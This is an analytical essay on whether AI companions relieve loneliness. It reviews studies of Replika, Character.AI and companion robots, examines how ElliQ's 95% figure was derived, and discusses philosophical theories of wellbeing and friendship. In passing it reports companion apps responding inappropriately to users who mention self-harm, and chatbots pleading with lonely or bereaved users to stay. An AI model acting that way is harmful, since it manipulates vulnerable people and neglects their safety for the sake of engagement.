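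These accounts show that people value their companions, but not how they would have done without them. People who got nothing out of a companion have mostly stopped using it, so surveys of users miss them. Some of the Stanford participants also described losses. One no longer talked to their husband, and another had stopped making friends and become "very lonely." A third sometimes turned to a chatbot when feeling low, then remembered that the character was fictional and felt even lonelier.

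An AI companion can be worse than no companion, especially for someone in crisis. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to users who mentioned depression or self-harm. If a user has nobody else to tell, no one will correct a bad reply.

The most quoted early evidence is a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month. *The Loneliness Divide* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 90% of them were lonely and that 30 (3%) said without prompting that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. If even a few of them were right, they benefited enormously, but the survey had no comparison group.

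Later research has been less encouraging. Yuan and colleagues found that Replika users' Reddit posts came to express more suicidal thoughts than similar people's posts did, and the three-week Replika trial found no clear effect on loneliness. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) mentions a more favourable South Korean study, in which students' loneliness fell by 15% and their social anxiety by 18% over four weeks with a chatbot. But the article mentions no comparison group, and in some other studies loneliness fell even among people who had no chatbot.

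### Wellbeing among Character.AI users

The Stanford researchers also tested whether people who used chatbots for company were better or worse off than other users. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month, and measured wellbeing by averaging each person's answers to six questions, on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure social networks, they asked how many friends and relatives each person could talk to about private matters. A smaller group of 237 people donated their chat histories.

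Just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But Stanford HAI reports that slightly over half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", so the researchers measured companionship in several ways. The table shows how each measure was associated with wellbeing, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Difference in wellbeing |
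|---|---|
| Companionship was the main purpose, compared with other purposes | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| Described the chatbot as a companion, compared with those who didn't | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| A larger share of companionship in donated chats (by one standard deviation) | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |
| More close friends and relatives (by one standard deviation) | 0.51 (0.44 to 0.57) |

The Stanford paper describes these figures as standardised, but the baseline in its models is about 4.6, which makes sense only on the original 1-to-7 scale. The differences are therefore probably in points on that scale. If so, people who mainly wanted companionship scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than other users.

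More intense chatbot use went with higher wellbeing, except among people who mainly wanted companionship. The researchers combined time spent, the number of chatbots people confided in, and questions about attachment into an intensity score. Among people who used chatbots mainly for other purposes, wellbeing rose by 0.30 points for each step up in intensity. For people who mainly wanted companionship, the slope was 0.31 lower, at −0.01, so the heaviest users in this group were about as well off as the lightest. The intensity score also included whether people were proud of using chatbots, and cheerful people may be more likely to say yes.

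The results for self-disclosure, meaning how willing people were to tell chatbots personal things, were more worrying. The slope relating self-disclosure to wellbeing was 0.08 for people with other purposes and 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30 for those who mainly wanted companionship. Companionship users who confided more were therefore worse off, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with better wellbeing. The donated chats suggest one reason. Of the conversations in which people disclosed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Someone who is thinking about suicide has low wellbeing and a lot to confide, whatever the chatbot does.

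The results for intensity and disclosure depend on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. Neither pattern was clear when the researchers instead classified people by how they described their chatbot.

#### Did companions make up for having few friends?

People with fewer close ties were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. If chatbots made up for missing friends, companionship users with few ties should have fared better relative to other users than those with many ties did. But the gap between the two groups shrank by only 0.07 points for each standard deviation increase in ties, and the confidence interval (−0.14 to 0.28) is consistent with the gap shrinking moderately or widening slightly.

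The figures in the paper appear to contradict Stanford HAI's summary of the study, which says that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small networks. Here are the model's predictions for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure, relative to someone average on both.

| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Few close ties | −0.87 | −0.15 |
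| Many close ties | 0.37 | 0.65 |

People with few ties had lower wellbeing than people with many, by 1.24 points among light users and 0.80 among heavy users. The researchers take this to mean that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends. The smaller gap among heavy users could equally mean that chatbots partly make up for having few friends. Both readings fit the same four predicted scores, so the survey can't show which is right. The predictions also cover every kind of chatbot use, including storytelling and homework, so they are weak evidence about companionship in particular.

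### Who turns to a companion?

People whose lives are going badly may be more likely to look for an AI companion, and this alone could make companions look harmful. Suppose bereavement lowers some people's wellbeing to 3.5, and talking to a chatbot then raises it to 4.0. If other chatbot users average 4.8, the companionship users will score 0.8 points lower in a survey, even though the chatbot helped them.

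The Stanford researchers adjusted for age, gender, being single and how long people had used Character.AI, but not for bereavement, illness or a recent move. Three of their six wellbeing questions were about loneliness, support from others and belonging, so a person with few ties will tend to score low on them even if the chatbot helps her a lot.

The researchers acknowledge that low wellbeing may lead people to use companions. Folk and Dunn's finding that people who felt isolated later used chatbots more makes this likely, and the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users didn't settle whether low wellbeing leads to companion use or the reverse. But companions could both attract unhappy people and make them unhappier, and the survey results would look much the same. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to recruit lonely people and randomly assign companions to some of them.

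### Robots in care homes

Trials of companion robots come closest to testing whether an AI companion can help people with few human ties, because many recruit older people who live alone or in care homes. The best known is Paro, a robotic baby seal with soft fur that moves and makes noises when someone strokes it but can't hold a conversation. Hayley Robinson and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 40 care-home residents in New Zealand either to spend time with Paro twice a week for 12 weeks or to continue their usual activities.

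Murayama and Takase report in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* that Paro's advantage was 7 points on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale. The standard deviation was 10, so the effect was 0.7 standard deviations, larger than in any of the chatbot trials. But the trial was so small that the true effect could easily be much smaller.

Results with other robots are mixed. Marian Banks and colleagues (2008) had either a real dog or AIBO, Sony's robot dog, visit residents of American care homes. Both reduced loneliness compared with no visits, and neither was clearly better. But with only 38 residents across three groups, the trial was probably too small to detect an advantage for the real dog unless it was very large. Murayama and Takase also describe a care-home trial of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot, which found no significant change in loneliness.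 The review of three trials of chatbots and robots in older people was too imprecise to distinguish a large benefit from serious harm.

For people with dementia, the most informative trial is by Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017). They assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents, to one of three groups: Paro, a robotic seal; the same seal with its robotic features switched off; or usual care. Residents given a seal held it for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. Those with the working robot talked to it and looked at it more than those with the switched-off one. In video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who received usual care. But the groups did not differ on a standard questionnaire about agitation.

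Much of the comfort may have come from holding something soft, since the robotic seal also made residents' expressions less blank when it was switched off. A soft object without robotics costs far less. The trial didn't measure loneliness, which is hard to measure in people who may not remember whether anyone visited yesterday.

### A robot with people behind it

In their own trial, Murayama and Takase recruited 73 people who lived alone in and around Tokyo and felt lonely, and randomly assigned about half of them to have BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, at home for four weeks. The 68 people who finished were 82 years old on average, and almost all were women.

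Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in participants with the robot and by 0.6 points in those without it. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is about 0.3 standard deviations if scores varied as much as in the Paro trial. When planning this trial, the researchers had assumed that a meaningful difference would be 7 points. General wellbeing also improved, but depression didn't clearly change, and neither did how often participants met or talked to friends, neighbours and relatives.

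However, people wrote most of the robot's conversation. When participants spoke to BOCCO emo, trained operators read their messages and wrote sympathetic replies, which the robot spoke aloud. Relatives could also send messages through it. The trial is therefore closer to the telephone calls in Texas than to a test of an AI companion. A language model could now write similar replies, but the experiments with AI labels suggest that people may find the same words less comforting if they know that no person wrote them.

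Staff from SECOM, one of the companies that provided the service, set up the robots and handed out the questionnaires. Participants filled in the forms themselves, but some may have wanted to please the visitor who had brought the robot. The trial excluded anyone with physical or cognitive impairments, so it offers little evidence about people who are housebound or have dementia, for whom the practical case for a companion robot is strongest.

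Robots that use language models are newer, and there is less evidence on them. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) describes a study in Britain and Japan of whether older people found one such robot acceptable. The study did not test whether the robot reduced loneliness.

### Where ElliQ's 95% comes from

ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reports a "95% reduction in loneliness" in a pilot with more than 800 people. New York State's Office for the Aging ran the pilot with Intuition Robotics, which makes the ElliQ robot. *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) repeats the figure for people who had used the robot for at least 30 days. No trial of a friend, a pet or a therapist has found a reduction close to that size.

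The 95% figure is almost certainly the share of people who reported feeling less lonely, not the amount by which their loneliness fell. Intuition Robotics' *The Results Are In* describes a survey sent to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. Of the 173 who completed it, 95.9% said the robot had reduced their loneliness. If 95 out of 100 people each went from 50 to 49 on the UCLA loneliness scale, 95% would be less lonely, but the average score would fall by only about 2%.

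Even the share of people who benefited is uncertain, because those who disliked the robot may have been less likely to reply. About 166 people reported a benefit, which is 60% of those who received the survey. The survey also relied on people's own judgment of whether ElliQ had helped, without comparing their loneliness with that of similar people who didn't have one.

Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist who has studied ElliQ, told The Robot Report that the next step would be a randomised trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else." Baycrest registered such a trial, *Effects of a proactive social robot for older adults*, in which older people living alone received ElliQ either immediately or after a wait. The registry lists it as completed, but Baycrest doesn't appear to have published the results. ElliQ may well help people like Divelbiss, but there is no good estimate of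 how much or how often.

### Could companions widen the gap?

Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue in *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Nature Human Behaviour, September 2026) that AI companions could help well-connected people more than isolated ones, even if they help the average user. As SmarterArticles describes the argument, people with strong families and friendships use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation or to calm down until a friend is free. Isolated people use them as a substitute, so they get less practice with real people, lose some of their social skills, and find it harder to make friends later.

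Research on the internet offers a precedent. In 2002, Robert Kraut and colleagues revisited its social effects with a new sample. People who were outgoing or well supported tended to do better the more they used the internet, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse. The researchers called this a "rich get richer" pattern.

Zhang Qiyang and her co-authors did not run a new trial, and the existing evidence supports only part of their argument. Isolated people seem more likely to use chatbots for companionship, though the tendency was slight in the Stanford survey. That survey didn't find that companionship use was linked to a larger drop in wellbeing among people with few ties. Nobody has shown that companions erode social skills over several years, or that they do so more in people who already had few friends.

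Inequality in wellbeing can also grow without isolated people becoming worse off. If a companion improves a popular student's wellbeing by four points and a lonely student's by two, the gap between them grows, but taking the companion away would leave the lonely student worse off. The argument for restricting companions is much stronger if the lonely student loses two points, for instance because she stops going to the one club where she might have met someone.

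Commercial incentives make that more likely, because a company could earn more by keeping a lonely customer talking than by helping her meet people. *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* (Uğuz, 2026) argues that companies may profit most from grieving, isolated or otherwise vulnerable people, because these users become attached easily and talk for longer. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be particularly susceptible to chatbots that plead with them to stay, since they have fewer others to look after.

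### The cost of saying no

Restricting AI companions can harm isolated people too. A ban might take away the only conversation a housebound man has all day, a far greater loss than it would be for a man with a busy family. Some of the students who credited Replika with stopping their suicidal thoughts might have had nobody else to turn to at that moment. Both people who advise waiting for long-term trials and people who promote companions should weigh what lonely users lose in the meantime against the friendships that users may never form if they rely on companions.

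Isolated people also have less human contact for a companion to displace, so any harm would come mainly from missed chances to form new ties. That risk varies from person to person. A 90-year-old who can't leave her bed has few chances to make friends by going out, so a companion probably takes little away from her. A shy 19-year-old who has just started university is surrounded by possible friends, and he might miss out on several of them if an app makes his evenings bearable. The argument that a companion is better than nothing is therefore far stronger for the 90-year-old, although both have few ties.

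The Stanford researchers suggest safeguards that would keep some of the benefit, such as directing users to human support when they seem to be in danger. Zhang Qiyang and her co-authors recommend crisis procedures, limits on emotionally manipulative features, and support for real relationships. These measures would help isolated users most, because others are less likely to notice when something goes wrong for them.

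### One lonely person or a whole care system

Suppose a woman can visit her father only on Sundays. If he enjoys talking to an AI companion on the other six days, she has good reason to get him one, provided it is safe and she keeps visiting. She doesn't need to wait for proof that it works for the average person, because she can watch whether he seems brighter and still goes to his card game, and take it away if he doesn't.

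A local authority responsible for 5,000 people like him can't treat their lack of company as fixed, because its budget partly determines how much company they get. Robot companions would supplement human contact if the authority kept its visitors, but would displace it if the authority cut visits because everyone now had a robot to talk to. This would be true even if no older person ever chose a robot over a visitor. The accounts would show the saving, but possibly no one would record the illnesses that a visitor would have noticed.

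The people who lose those visits would mostly be those who couldn't pay for their own. Arslanagic-Wakefield, in *Artificial intelligence could turn human contact into a prerogative of the wealthy*, warns that human attention could become a privilege. In the 2025 commentary *A fake friend AI companions are exactly that*, a law professor warns that people have lost sight of what might go wrong when they outsource companionship.

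Human contact can also be easier to provide than the better-than-nothing argument implies. The Texas trial relied on short calls from people with little training. A volunteer with five hours a week could make 30 ten-minute calls, enough to ring ten people three times each. Volunteers are hard to find and keep, and they can't answer at three in the morning, but people often have no company because nobody has organised any.

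A care system should compare an AI companion with the human contact the same money would buy. A useful trial would randomly assign lonely older people to receive a companion, regular calls from a volunteer, or cheaper versions of both, with equal spending per person. It would need to include housebound people and people with early dementia, and to record falls, missed medication and hospital admissions as well as loneliness. If the companion relieved loneliness at night and the volunteers noticed more health problems, the care system would have a reason to pay for both.

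## Would feeling accompanied be enough for a good life?

Suppose an AI companion matched a close friend on every measure of health, mood and loneliness for as long as researchers followed its users. Like the widow whose friend's letters came from a hired writer, those users might still be missing something, depending on what wellbeing is.

Philosophers use "wellbeing" for whatever is good for a person in itself, not just as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of it into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. These theories have different implications for two people whose AI companions make them feel exactly as good as friends would. Anna wants a friend who really cares about her. Ben has had close friends, knows that his companion is software, and prefers it.

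### Three theories of wellbeing

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Anna and Ben feel as good as they would with human friends, so hedonism implies that they are just as well off. If Anna is sometimes sad that her companion doesn't care about her, that sadness makes her life worse, but the mood measures already include it. Hedonism is appealing because it is hard to see how something could be bad for Anna if it never affects how she feels. Critics reply that it gives too much weight to the quantity of pleasure. It implies that an oyster with one faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a person with eighty full years, which some hedonists accept.

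Desire theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want, and believing that they have it isn't enough. Anna wants someone to care about her, and nobody at the other end does, so she is worse off than she would be with a friend, whereas Ben gets exactly what he wants.

However, people can want things that do them no good. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. If every satisfied desire made a life better, taking the drug would improve the addict's life. An AI companion could work a little like this, since some participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues came to want the AI more while liking it less. Desire theorists can answer that desires about one's life as a whole should take priority, and few people want to be addicts.

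That leaves the case of an orphan who grows up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he can't picture any other life. Some theorists therefore count only the desires people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. Ben's preference passes that test fairly easily, because he knows what close friendship is like. The same preference in a 15-year-old who has never had a close friend would be much weaker evidence of what is good for him.

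According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them, and friendship is often on the list. If an AI companion isn't a friend, Anna and Ben both lack something good, even though Ben doesn't mind. Many people find this elitist. A hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits only people who enjoy or want it, avoids this charge.

| Theory | Anna, who wants a real friend | Ben, who prefers software |
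|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Lacks nothing | Lacks nothing |
| Desire theory | Lacks what she wants | Lacks nothing, if his preference is well informed |
| Objective list | Lacks friendship | Lacks friendship |
| Hybrid | Lacks friendship | Lacks little or nothing |

Even the strictest list of what makes a life good usually includes pleasure as well as friendship, so an AI companion could make an isolated person better off overall. But if researchers find equal mood and life satisfaction and conclude that the AI is as good for people as a friend, they have assumed something close to hedonism.

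### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain to give you the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank, unaware that you were there. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life, because people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of doing so. If he was right, something besides experience matters to wellbeing.

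Most people share his reaction. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 66 chose reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as fear that the machine would malfunction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a later study in which professional philosophers made this kind of mistake about as often as everyone else.

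A more serious objection is that people may just prefer the life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in a 2010 study. He told participants that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. In the most-quoted version, real life meant a maximum-security prison, and only 13% chose to leave. When it meant life as a millionaire in Monaco, half still preferred the machine. This suggests that people either don't value reality for its own sake or have some other reason to stay. They may stay because of other people rather than inertia. Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone they had ever known, and another researcher's experiments suggest that this accounts for part of the effect.

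Weijers tried to rule out a preference for the familiar by asking participants about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. About 55% said the machine would be better for him. But Weijers had also told them that Boris's life would be far more enjoyable there, so they may have valued reality but valued the extra pleasure more.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the test but specified that Boris would be equally happy either way. This is the version closest to an AI companion that matches a friend on every measure. Of 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. Most of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey offered no "makes no difference" option, but participants explained their answers, and only one of the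 73 said the choice made no difference.

Rowland's result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, but not of how much. When happiness is equal, people lose none by choosing reality, so even someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true should choose reality in case hedonism is false. The earlier result with Boris suggests the weight is limited, since about half of the participants would give up reality for a much happier life. Most people would probably rather have the friend than an AI that felt just as good, and many would still understand a very lonely person who chose the AI over having no companion.

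People's preferences also don't prove what is good for them. They may prefer the real life partly for moral reasons, because a person in a machine does nothing for anyone else. This is especially likely with friendship, since a real friendship benefits two people. Someone who thinks Anna should have a human friend may also be thinking of the friend's wellbeing.

### How an AI companion differs from the machine

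A person inside Nozick's machine doesn't know that their experiences are simulated, whereas most users of AI companions, including Ben, know they are talking to software. Ben can also talk to his companion in the evening and argue with his brother at breakfast, while a person in the machine has lost every real relationship and achievement. Someone can therefore reject the machine and still accept a companion as one part of a life.

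Some variations on the thought experiment are closer to AI companions. Vlad's *Re-Examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* proposes a machine that people use for shorter, extendable sessions while remembering their real lives. In a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), 29% of people said they would enter an experience machine, but 53% said they would take a pill with similar benefits. The pill changes how people feel without cutting them off from the world. An AI companion falls in between, because the user's world stays real but one relationship in it is simulated.

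De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But people control most of the other characters in Second Life. Two users who talk there every night for five years have a real relationship even though the place is simulated, whereas Ben's relationship is itself simulated.

### Can a machine be a friend?

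Objective-list theories count against AI companions only if the companions aren't friends. Aristotle held that friends each wish the other well for the other's own sake, and both know it. He ranked friendships of this kind, between people who value each other's character, above those based on usefulness or pleasure.

The Irish philosopher John Danaher has given the best-known defence of robot friends. In an essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, he sets out the argument he opposes. The argument is that the best friendships need mutual concern, honesty about oneself, equality, and a variety of shared activities, and that robots can't be friends of this kind because they can't meet all four conditions.

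Three of these conditions are weaker obstacles than they seem. Current products offer little variety, but a robot that could cook and go for walks would offer more. A company could build an honest companion that never claimed to have missed its user. Requiring strict equality would rule out many good human friendships, such as one between a retired teacher and her former pupil. The argument therefore depends mainly on mutual concern, which seems to require a mind.

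Danaher replies that nobody can see into a human friend's mind either. We infer that people care about us from what they consistently do, so he thinks it would be arbitrary to ask more of a robot that did the same. He argues in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019) that it is reasonable to regard robots as friends, even in the highest sense.

This confuses the evidence for friendship with friendship itself. If a man learned that his companion of twenty years had been an actor on a salary, he would conclude that they had never been friends, not that the friendship ended when he found out. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, similarly argues that someone who behaves kindly but feels no attachment isn't a real friend. It also isn't arbitrary to ask for more evidence from software than from a person. When a person is kind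 for years and makes sacrifices to do it, the likeliest explanation is that they care. When a chatbot is kind, another good explanation is that a company trained it on human writing and then rewarded it for pleasing people. Kind words from a chatbot are therefore weak evidence that it cares, though they don't show that it doesn't.

Sven Nyholm, a philosopher who works on robot ethics, objects in Utrecht University's *Can humans be friends with a robot?* that we care about what other people think of us, and that robots can't return our feelings because they have no emotions. But Nyholm and Frank conclude in *From Sex Robots to Love Robots* that mutual love with a robot is possible in principle, though hard to achieve.

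Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that nobody can be a friend *to* an AI. Being a friend means caring about the other's good for its own sake, so the other must have a good of its own. A camel has one because it can be healthy or sick regardless of what anyone wants from it, whereas a car's condition is good or bad only relative to what people use it for. Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays a character in despair so that therapists can practise on it, and that would be broken if it became cheerful. What counts as good for it depends entirely on its job, and they think the same is true of an AI companion.

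The example works well for Lamentbot, but the general argument has a gap. People have bred dogs to be gentle companions, and dogs still have a good of their own, as Lott and Hasselberger accept. So serving a human purpose can't be what prevents AI from having one. They answer that dogs are living beings and not mere tools, but they leave open whether only living things can have a good of their own. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the view that an AI agent's wellbeing would depend on whether it is attracted to some actions or merely disposed to perform them. Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, doubts that current models have desires, because she thinks desires require feelings. That is a reasonable view of today's systems, but it rests on a theory of the mind that other philosophers reject.

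Danaher also has a more modest position, which is easier to defend. A regular tennis partner could lie about his job and family without spoiling the game, and people value such friendships. An AI companion might be a friend in roughly that sense. It might also improve friendships between people, even if it were nobody's friend itself. If a robot helped an old man to wash and dress, his daughter could spend her visits talking to him as an equal instead of nursing him.

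### What if an AI could care?

If an AI system came to care about Anna, she would have what she wanted, even if their conversations stayed the same. Most objective-list theorists would have to reconsider whether she lacked a friend. A hedonist would say that nothing had changed for Anna, but that there might now be a second being whose pleasure and pain counted.

Anna would still need some reason to believe that her companion cared about her. In Aristotle's account, friends know of each other's goodwill, but a companion that had started to care might sound exactly like one that hadn't.

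Selling the companion would also become harder to justify. Anna could interrupt it, reset it or cancel her subscription, and it couldn't leave. Its care could still be real, since parents don't choose to love their children either. But a friend whom one person owns and can delete is in a terrible position, and anyone who cared about it for its own sake would want it to be free to refuse her. The features that make companions convenient today would therefore be reasons not to build ones that could care. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has raised a related worry about building conscious robots that would always cheerfully sacrifice themselves for humans.

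### Is deception a harm in itself?

Elder (2016) asks readers to choose between two lives that would feel the same from the inside, one with genuine friends and one with actors who never exploit them but don't care about them either. She expects most people to choose the genuine friends, and takes this as a sign that real friendship is valuable apart from the feelings it brings. As with Boris, readers give up nothing by making this choice, so it can't show how valuable real friendship is.

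Elder's main concern is care homes, where a resident with dementia may believe that a robot loves them. Aristotle thought that faking friendship was worse than counterfeiting money, because friendship is worth more. Elder updates the comparison by imagining a care home that pays confused residents in Monopoly money for small jobs. The residents might be delighted and never try to spend it, but the staff would still be doing something wrong.

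One reader objected that the realistic alternative for many residents is no company at all. Elder agreed that deceiving them might sometimes be the best choice available, but said that it would still have a moral downside, which carers should reduce where they can. For example, she prefers a robotic seal to a robotic baby, because residents are less likely to mistake it for the real thing. This seems right, because a carer who sees the deception as a downside will look for honest ways to give the same comfort, even when residents already seem happy.

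Ben isn't deceived, so deception can't be what is wrong with his companion. The philosopher Ruby Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, whom she calls delusional, from those who knowingly play make-believe. Many users probably move between believing and pretending.

Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that users who relate to an AI as they would to a friend, giving and expecting care, can suffer a harm even if they know the truth. In her view, they are trying to exercise one of the most valuable human capacities and must fail. She compares this to having someone block your way along the pavement, which is bad even if you could walk elsewhere. Helton accepts that relief from loneliness may outweigh this harm.

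Luke Roelofs, another philosopher, replied that it matters who does the blocking. If he ties his own legs together for a performance, nothing has gone wrong. Someone who knowingly treats an AI as a friend to feel less lonely may likewise achieve what she set out to do. The reply is persuasive in Ben's case, but less so for someone like Anna, who knows that the AI can't care but keeps hoping it will. Roelofs suspects that the real damage is to social skills that people stop using, which long-term studies would have to test.

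### Being needed

Lott and Hasselberger also argue that people flourish by loving others as well as by being loved. An AI companion needs nothing, so its user cannot look after it. The studies of giving and receiving support leave open whether feeling useful is enough, and theories of wellbeing disagree about this too. Imagine a man who waters his neighbour's plants every summer and learns after ten years that they are plastic. A hedonist would count the pleasure he took in the errand over those ten summers and his distress when he found out. A desire theorist would say that his desire to help her was never fulfilled. An AI companion with pretend needs would put its user in the same position.

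But even if people need someone to depend on them, that someone doesn't have to be their companion. Ben might coach a children's football team on Saturdays and talk to his AI on Sunday nights. The argument is much stronger against a life in which the AI is the only company. It also suggests a different kind of help for a housebound widow, such as a weekly video call in which she listens to a child practise reading. More dependence isn't always better, though, for example when someone has to look after a parent with dementia around the clock.

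### Living well alone

Aristotle claimed that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. Some people seem to have done so, such as the hermits who have sought solitude for religious reasons for centuries. The psychiatrist Anthony Storr argued in *Solitude* (1988) that absorbing work can give a life as much meaning as close relationships. But a few hermits aren't enough to refute the theory that people need to belong, and many of them had visitors, wrote letters or felt close to God.

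The effects of being alone appear to depend a great deal on whether people choose it. Netta Weinstein and colleagues (2023) followed 178 British and American adults for up to three weeks. On days when people spent more time alone, they felt less stressed and freer to be themselves, but also lonelier and less satisfied. These drawbacks shrank or disappeared when people had chosen to be alone.

A life can therefore go well without close friendship, much as it can go well without children or music. *Happiness in the AI age* (Verhoef and Ugar, 2026) discusses the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who tied happiness to personal fulfilment, friendship with those near us and just relations with distant others. A solitary beekeeper who loves her work and deals fairly with her customers has two of the three. Her life can be good even if the AI she enjoys talking to in the evening isn't a friend.

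But her life is good because of the bees and her own temperament, so it isn't evidence that feeling accompanied can replace friendship. It is also little comfort to Anna, who didn't choose to be without friends. After a few years with her companion, Anna might want friends less. On a simple desire theory, her life would then have improved, even though the only change was that she had stopped hoping for a friend.
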